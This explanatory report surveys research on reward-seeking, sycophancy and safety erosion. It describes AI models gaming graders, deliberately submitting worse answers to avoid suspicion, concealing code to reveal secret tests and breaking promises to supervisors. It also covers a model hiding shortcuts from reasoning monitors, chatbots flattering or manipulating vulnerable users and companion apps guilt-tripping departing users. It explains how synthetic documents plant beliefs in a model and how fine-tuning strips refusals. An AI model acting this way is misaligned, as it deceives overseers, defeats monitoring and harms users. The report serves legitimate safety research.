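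A model can cheat in such ways without thinking about a grader. For example, it might learn to skip difficult software tests simply because training rewarded skipping them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reserve the term reward-seeking for a model that forms beliefs about its grader and lets them guide its actions. The grader may be a reward model in training, an automatic check in a test, or a monitor in a released product. A reward-seeking model does not have to cheat, because honest work is often the best way to score well.

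Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research describe a case in which a user asked an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. In tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two unreleased versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. These rates don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the tests gave the models information about graders.

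Newer models show signs of the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which describes a case where the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

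Højmark and colleagues cite studies, including a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as evidence that rewarding models for cheating on training tasks also makes them misbehave in situations unlike those tasks. Their explanation is that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. One remedy, called inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that the rewarded behaviour no longer conflicts with its instructions. This helps, but later research found that bad behaviour can still spread to other situations.

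Reward-seeking can also vary with the setting. In ordinary chat, a model might rely on simple habits that please users, but in agent tasks that resemble its training environments, it might reason explicitly about graders. Good behaviour in chat would then be weak evidence that the model behaves well as a coding agent.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developer when the grader and developer prefer the same output. To tell which kind a model is, researchers have to make it believe that these preferences differ. Stating the difference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models may recognise it as a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, the model treated the contrast as a test and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

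The researchers therefore trained the model further to change its beliefs. They used a language model to write thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, academic papers and company memos, set in a world where the desired belief was true. They then trained the model on these documents as in pretraining. The documents described what graders and other parties wanted but never showed an AI model acting on it, because the model being trained might simply have imitated that behaviour.

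Most of the experiments used harmless choices of coding style. In Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or a comprehension (a compact one-line expression), put text in single or double quotation marks, and have a program handle errors gracefully or stop at once. None of these choices is right or wrong in itself, so there is little reason for a model to choose one over another except that someone else prefers it. In one fake transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotation marks a commitment.

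Early trials ran into a problem. A model that learned that graders liked comprehensions might write more of them because it assumed that users liked them too. The researchers solved this by teaching each model two opposing preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and the developer wanted loops, while another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

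$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is the share of answers that contain feature $f$, such as comprehensions. $G_f$ means that the model has learned that the grader wants $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that it has learned that the developer wants the opposite. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A gap of zero would mean that swapping the two preferences made no difference, and a negative gap would mean that the model followed the developer's preference over the grader's. The researchers ran the same comparison with users in place of the developer, and with a fictional European law as a control that they expected to have little effect.

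Percentages are awkward for features that a model almost always or almost never uses, because they leave little room to move. When they averaged results, the researchers therefore compared log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates in the first formula. A rise from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4 to this measure, while a rise from 98% to 99% adds about 0.7 because it halves the exceptions.

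To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party each time. On the other three coding tests, it was right for the grader and leadership versions but showed the user version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the user version rather than the measure, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had been the least effective. That explanation is plausible, but the method still has not reliably identified a model that puts users first.

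### The rise during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run designed to improve capability, with no safety training. For each version, the researchers trained 36 copies to cover every combination of party pair, coding feature and direction of disagreement. They then measured the copies' coding style on 14 tests.

The average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early version to the late one, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or the fictional law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little. This is the most informative part of the result, because those gaps should also have grown if later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents or deferring to authority. The researchers also considered whether longer reasoning had given later versions more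 chances to recall the documents, but concluded that neither this nor any other alternative they examined explained the rise.

The trend was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why, but on the tasks with mixed results the models may have been less inclined to think about graders or may have recalled the documents less often.

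The average increase is statistically almost certain, but this accounts only for variation between sampled answers. All four versions came from one training run of one model family. Another run with different tasks or graders might produce a smaller increase or none.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Because a preference for single quotation marks is harmless, Højmark and colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demanded honesty. The other set reversed these priorities. The models then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool during a coding task, although they needed the tool to finish.

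| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of promise-breaking in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the software tests regardless, called its own plan "explicit deception", then made the promise and broke it.

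The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing did not make the model much more dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the same documents said that leadership wanted the task finished. Developers could take some comfort from this, since a grader that reliably rewards honesty would apparently produce a mostly honest model. But that honesty would depend on the model's beliefs about the grader, and those beliefs can be wrong or change from one setting to another.

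In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Again, the late version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader than the early version's did. However, both tests resembled the situations in the documents, so they don't show how far the effect extends beyond such situations.

### Models trained to cheat

If the measure is valid, it should rise when training rewards cheating. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, supplied two models it had trained on coding tasks where a program checked the result. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals, using comprehensions and loops as the feature.

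The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that the gpt-oss model had learned the lesson more strongly, which mildly supports the measure. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than one trick.

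The researchers suggest that developers could track the gap during training as an early warning that a grader is rewarding something it shouldn't. A rising gap would be useful evidence, but a low one would be harder to interpret. The team had to revise its documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a low gap on a new model might only mean that the documents had not worked.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

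Much of the evidence for reward-seeking comes from models' written reasoning, and training can make that evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The model learned to mention shortcuts less without taking fewer of them.

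Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by the words in its reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

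If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most shortcuts were still mentioned in the model's reasoning, so the reasoning remained useful to a monitor, although much less reliable than before.

In a comparable Google run, the grader could not see the reasoning, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and the result doesn't show that the model intended to hide anything. Reinforcement learning makes penalised words less likely whether or not a model understands why. Either way, the developer risks removing the signs of cheating instead of discouraging it.

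Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

### Whether the findings apply to released products

The o3 versions were not products. Developers normally add safety training before release to correct the kind of behaviour that Højmark and colleagues found. The study therefore shows what reinforcement learning for capability can do when nothing counteracts it, but not how often a product behaves dishonestly to score well.

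The same study does offer some evidence about released models. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, already favoured the grader by 33 points on average, while unmodified Kimi K2.5 showed almost no preference. The documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a Chinese model. Differences in how convincing the documents were could also bias the size of any single gap. Still, the gpt-oss result suggests that release preparations don't always remove reward-seeking.

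In a more recent model, described in Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, internal signs of awareness of a grader grew during training. Suppressing these signs lowered the model's reward, but the effects were mostly superficial, such as less of the style and presentation that graders favour. The researchers saw no serious increase in misbehaviour. The signs were weaker in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. This is good evidence that a model can be aware of its grader without its good behaviour depending on that awareness, at least in the situations Anthropic tested.

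Supporters of the repair view can also point out that visible misbehaviour fell through 2025 while companies scaled up reinforcement learning. If a simple version of the grader argument were right, it should have risen. The trend has not been smooth, as METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows, but in December Cawley (2026) reported on findings that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks (*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*).

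That improvement is real and valuable to users, who care how a product behaves whatever the model's motives. It is weaker evidence about those motives, because a reward-seeking model would also behave well when it recognised a test. The best reply to this objection is still that Claude Opus 4.5 behaved better although it recognised tests less often.

### Whether safety training changes motives

Safety training may do more than teach a model what evaluators want to see. The ethical explanations that helped correct Claude's blackmail behavior were examples to imitate, with no score to maximize. The broad gains in OpenAI's beneficial-traits study would also be expected if the training had changed the model's general aims.

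Both results could also occur if a model that seeks high scores learned from safety training that graders reward honesty and restraint, then applied that lesson widely. Højmark and colleagues' companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), warns that training against misbehaviour may only update the model's beliefs about what graders reward. Reward-seeking is hard to train away because a model that correctly predicts how it will be graded earns full reward, so there is nothing to penalise.

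A little evidence supports this concern. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested training meant to stop scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. The training greatly reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it, and Apollo Research acknowledges that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicated the results. Højmark and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that the benefits carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model had been more aware of its graders during training.

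A model's reason for pursuing a high score also matters. A model might treat the grader's approval as an end in itself, or it might seek approval to avoid modification or to keep some other goal intact until it has more freedom to act on it. Both kinds of model would look the same under supervision. Without supervision, the first would have nothing to guide it, and the second would have no further reason to cooperate. The measure Højmark and colleagues developed cannot distinguish between them.

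### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to repeat the honesty experiment on one model before and after safety training. The researchers would train copies of each version on the opposing sets of documents and add another set stating that nobody grades work of this kind. They would then give all the copies tasks that resemble real use. The explanations make different predictions for the safety-trained version:

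| What the model has learned about the grader | If safety training changed its motives | If safety training changed only its beliefs about graders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Honest | Honest |
| The grader rewards honesty | Honest | Honest |
| The grader rewards finishing at all costs | Honest | Often dishonest |
| Nobody grades this work | Honest | Hard to predict |

Ordinary testing covers only the top row, where the predictions agree. The third row is the most informative. A late o3 version with no safety training broke its promise 87% of the time when it held the belief in that row. If the rate fell to a few per cent after safety training and stayed there under all four conditions, that would be strong evidence that the model's motives had changed. A low rate in the top row and a high one in the third would support the grader view. An intermediate result is quite possible, and the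 remaining gap would then indicate how much of the model's honesty still depended on its grader.

The experiment would need to check that the safety-trained model had absorbed the documents. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often answer direct questions about the planted beliefs but failed to recall them during complicated tasks. More capable models may also realise that a belief was planted and refuse to act on it. One safeguard would be to use the same documents and tasks with a model trained to cheat. If the method found no gap even in that model, a small gap in the safety-trained one would prove nothing. The experiment would also need several separate training runs, because the existing trend comes from only one.

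## Do user ratings and retention figures pull products away from intended behaviour?

Once a product is in use, its users also grade it, through feedback such as thumbs-up clicks and through whether they come back the next day. To decide which version to release, companies usually run an A/B test: they give a new version to a random group of users and compare that group's ratings and habits with everyone else's.

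Some people expect user ratings and retention figures to correct bad behaviour, because users abandon products that fail them. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong gave a version of this argument in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), saying that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". But Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy, because users like it.

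Each argument holds for some faults. Users soon notice when an assistant gets train times wrong, but they may never notice when it agrees with them too readily. So the disagreement is mostly about faults that users enjoy or cannot see.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Each update combined many small post-training changes that staff had first tested separately. The April 2025 candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of users' earlier conversations. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI later said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that it believed they had together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

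A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, while the reward based on user signals scores it two points above. If the two weights add up to one and the user signals have weight $w$, the flattering answer's overall advantage is:

$$2w - (1 - w) = 3w - 1$$

Flattery is at a disadvantage as long as $w$ is below one-third. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.1 and two changes would each add 0.15. After either change alone, flattery's advantage is −0.25, and with $\beta = 0.1$ a model that initially flattered 20% of the time would end up flattering 2% of the time. After both changes, the advantage is +0.2 and the rate is 65%. A team that tested the changes one at a time would see nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights.

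In OpenAI's review, the combined candidate generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and users in a small A/B test liked it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and none measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who try out each new model by hand said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite their unease because the figures from the test questions and the A/B test were favourable.

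OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

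### What employees told reporters

OpenAI did not say in its accounts whether the update had made people use ChatGPT more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and learned that it apparently had. OpenAI had built many versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the product team.

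Accounts differ on whether staff had raised concerns about sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. The difference bears on whether better testing would fix such faults. A missing test is easy to add, but a company that overrode a warning because usage looked good might also override a bad test result.

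The rollback was also only partial. OpenAI returned to a late-March version, known internally as GG, because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said on X made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

OpenAI had started training on users' choices well before April. Sam Schechner and colleagues described the method in a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied heavily on it hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare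 answers from two models. One person who worked on the model said the effect on daily users was a "'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI knows its own training recipe and test results, but it chose what to disclose while its reputation was suffering. The reporters relied on people's memories of meetings and dashboards, and many of those people spoke anonymously. Neither newspaper printed a figure for the rise in daily use, and the "wow" remark was about GPT-4o's training on user signals in general, not about HH. The accounts are good evidence that OpenAI trained on users' choices, that usage rose, and that the version users favoured flattered them, but weak evidence about how much of the rise came from flattery. HH also contained other changes, and some people may have returned because it remembered them better.

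### Meta's experiment with heart emojis

Meta has published the kind of detail missing from OpenAI's case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages from the company's Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji from the user, as only about one in a thousand does. The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. Among new users, a share of hearted messages ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up clicks.

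The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all three, but varied the weight on predicted hearts. Live users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
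| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. When hearts were given the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Its tone also became bubblier, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions. The reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it gave justified refusals low scores because people seldom heart a refusal.

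The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. Even so, this rarely used signal changed the chatbot's manner for everyone who used that version. Han and colleagues measured tone, helpfulness and safety rather than sycophancy, so their experiment doesn't show that the model agreed with more false beliefs.

The chatbot's goodbyes give some support to those who trust feedback. Repeatedly ending conversations presumably reduces time spent, so a company that tracks both hearts and time spent would notice the problem. Comparing product metrics can reveal problems when the metrics are wrong in different directions. But hearts, side-by-side choices and daily return may all favour flattery, in which case the company would not detect it from any of them.

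User signals can also shape a product without being used to train it. The predicted rate of heart reactions correlated strongly (0.95) with the actual changes across ten earlier model versions, and Han and colleagues suggest using the prediction, alongside other checks, to block releases that users would like less. Selection alone has a weak effect, since a choice among eight candidates supplies at most three bits of information, while reinforcement learning scores many thousands of answers. But when developers have already trained the candidates on user signals, an A/B test will tend to pick the one in which that training worked best. According to the employees, this is roughly what happened with HH.

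### Simulated users and the susceptible few

Ratings and retention are averages, and a model can raise an average by treating different people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed this in simulation several months before the GPT-4o update. They repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, on ratings from other language models playing its users. In one scenario, a person struggling with a temptation such as drug use talked to a therapy chatbot. In another, a booking assistant's software failed but the user couldn't see the error.

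When all the simulated users approved of bad behaviour, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use and to tell users falsely that their bookings had gone through. That result was partly built in, because the researchers had written users who would reward it. A second experiment, in which only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, is more informative. Those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and went on giving sensible advice to the other 98%. This earns approval from both groups, whereas any single way of answering displeases one of them. The exact hint didn't matter much, and the effect persisted when the descriptions no longer called anyone gullible.

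Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. In the 2% case, the scores were the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data, even as three-quarters of the training mix, improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round helped in some scenarios, but in the booking scenario the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them instead.

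Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and they concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly, but all of these models are now old and small. The study shows that ordinary training on approval can produce such targeting, but not whether this happens in any product. A product would need some way to recognise susceptible people, which memory could provide. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

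An A/B test would be a poor way to find out. In autumn 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 would include about seven of them. If a new version made all seven worse and also made them use ChatGPT more, the group's average use would rise slightly, and the company would count that in the new version's favour.

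### What flattering advice does to ordinary users

Cheng and colleagues studied the general population instead. They put advice questions to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a conflict. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

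They then ran three preregistered experiments on the effects of such answers. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference between the flattering and disapproving conditions on a seven-point scale.

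| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they were also 13% more inclined to use the same chatbot again for similar questions. Neither a warmer tone nor labelling the reply as written by a person or an AI significantly changed how they judged the conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

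The live chat had the smallest effects and is the best guide to real use, but even its comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reproduces the instructions given to GPT-4o, which told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. The study therefore compared a model that always approved with one that always disapproved. A balanced model might bring people back nearly as often as the approving one, in which case the commercial incentive to flatter would be smaller than the 13% figure suggests. The researchers had no neutral condition because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval.

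The experiments also recorded what people said they would do after a single conversation, not whether they came back. Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who was not involved, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse over longer use, so its effects may compound (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). People might also tire of constant agreement. Still, the stated wish to return fits what OpenAI's employees said about HH, which is a quite different kind of evidence.

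Return visits are a doubtful sign of benefit for another reason. In a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it longer each day tended to have worse social and emotional outcomes. The researchers stress that this is a correlation. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more. If heavy use can be a symptom of loneliness, a company can't treat a rise in daily use as proof that its product is helping.

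### Companion apps and advertising

Companion apps sell conversation, usually with a friendly or romantic character, so their makers have the most direct interest in keeping it going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and said goodbye. The researchers ran this test 200 times per app and looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to hold the user back.

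In an audit of six apps, manipulative replies appeared in 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37% across the five. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' wellbeing, produced none. This contrast suggests that manipulative farewells are a choice rather than an automatic result of the technology. The audit can't establish whether they come from training on engagement, a system prompt, or the way someone wrote the character.

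Manipulative farewells keep users engaged in the short run. In an experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a custom-built AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the companion replied with a plain farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed 16 seconds. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. In three-quarters of a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

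In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that people who had received manipulative farewells were more inclined to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. Feedback measured over months would eventually correct the behaviour, but a company that tracked only session length would see an improvement.

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, after families had sued it over the deaths of minors who used its product. It agreed to settle several of the lawsuits in January 2026. If the lawsuits contributed to the change, the correction came from the families and the courts, long after the company could have acted on its ratings and usage figures.

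Advertising might strengthen the pull towards engagement, because an app that shows advertisements can earn more from a longer visit, whereas a subscriber pays the same however long they stay. The evidence so far is thin. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements at the time of the audit, and they include both the highest rates of manipulation and the lowest among the commercial apps. ChatGPT is the obvious general assistant to watch. Altman put off work on advertising in December 2025 to focus on improving the chatbot, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). ChatGPT's Free and Go plans began showing advertisements in February 2026, as AI News Hub reported in *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026). OpenAI withdrew several models within days of that change, so it would be hard to isolate the effect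 of the advertisements, even with a careful before-and-after comparison.

### Backlash in both directions

The GPT-4o update is also the best example of user feedback working as its defenders say it should. Public complaints led OpenAI to begin withdrawing the update within three days, after weeks of testing had failed to prevent its release. OpenAI says it then adjusted its training to keep user signals from having too much influence. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable".

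Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 was safer. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises. These tests were mostly about people in distress, so they are weaker evidence of whether GPT-5 stopped praising bad business plans.

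GPT-5's launch set off a large backlash among users, which Platformer linked partly to OpenAI's decision to cut off GPT-4o immediately. People complained that the new model was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal in the accompanying memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

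According to the Journal article that Low reposted, Altman called in December for "better use of user signals" and gave the top of the LM Arena rankings as an example of where OpenAI should be. A spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. A warmer model need not be more sycophantic, and OpenAI may have learned to separate the two, but the pressure that produced HH plainly remained.

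OpenAI eventually removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after announcing the decision on 29 January. Business customers who had built custom versions on the model kept access until 3 April (OpenAI, 2026). Users protested again. The #keep4o movement rejected the description of the model as excessively flattering or emotionally dangerous, and said that people relied on it for their work and their stability. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, and estimated this at about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. The New York Times had written of hundreds of millions, so the true number may be several times higher.

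The retirement of GPT-4o shows that OpenAI will sometimes overrule its most attached users. It is a fairly weak test of the broader question, because losing all of those users would barely have changed the company's figures. The 0.1% probably also understates how many people would have liked GPT-4o, since it was no longer the default and only subscribers could choose it. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI gave up a behaviour that most users enjoy and accepted a visible drop in daily use.

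### Evidence that would settle the question

Developers could answer part of this with data they already have. OpenAI has A/B results for many past versions of its models, and it could run the same sycophancy test on all of them. If users returned daily at higher rates to the more sycophantic versions, among models of similar ability, then feedback rewards sycophancy. If there were no relationship, or a negative one, HH's sycophancy was probably specific to its mix of reward signals. If developers published the weight of user signals in each training run, as Meta's researchers did, outsiders could check whether sycophancy rises with that weight.

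Finding out whether users end up better or worse off would take a long randomised trial. A company would randomly assign users to models that differ only in the weight given to user signals, including one with zero weight, and follow the users for six months or a year. It would record whether they returned each day, along with outcomes they don't rate in the moment, such as the accuracy of their beliefs, the quality of their relationships and whether they later regretted following the model's advice. If feedback corrects sycophancy, the flattering model's advantage in daily return should fade as users notice the harm, whereas if feedback rewards sycophancy, the advantage should last while the other outcomes get worse.

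Such a trial would have to be large enough to detect rare harms. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania under the first model, as in OpenAI's estimate, and the second model doubles that rate. The trial would need about 34,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is feasible for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Time is the greater obstacle, because OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a model could be obsolete before a year-long trial of it finished. The company would have to keep the trial versions unchanged while it updated the product for everyone else.

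## Does intended behaviour survive a customer's fine-tuning?

User feedback changes a product through its developer, but a business that fine-tunes a released model changes it directly, usually for an ordinary reason such as teaching it the firm's vocabulary or report layout. The training data seldom includes examples of refusing dangerous requests or protecting personal details, so it does little to reinforce those habits. If post-training changes the model only superficially, fine-tuning on harmless data should be enough to wear away the developer's safeguards.

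### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran the best-known early test in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, with one pass through public datasets of ordinary requests and good answers. Of these datasets, Alpaca and Dolly cover everyday questions and writing tasks, and LLaVA-Instruct adds questions about images. They then gave each model 330 requests that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows how many requests drew an answer that scored 5.

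| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For Llama 2, the researchers had followed Meta's recommended settings. Raising the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and averaging fewer examples per step generally increased the damage. Extra passes through the data did not necessarily make it worse, perhaps because an overtrained model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. OpenAI's service let customers choose only the number of passes, so they could not lower the learning rate to protect their models.

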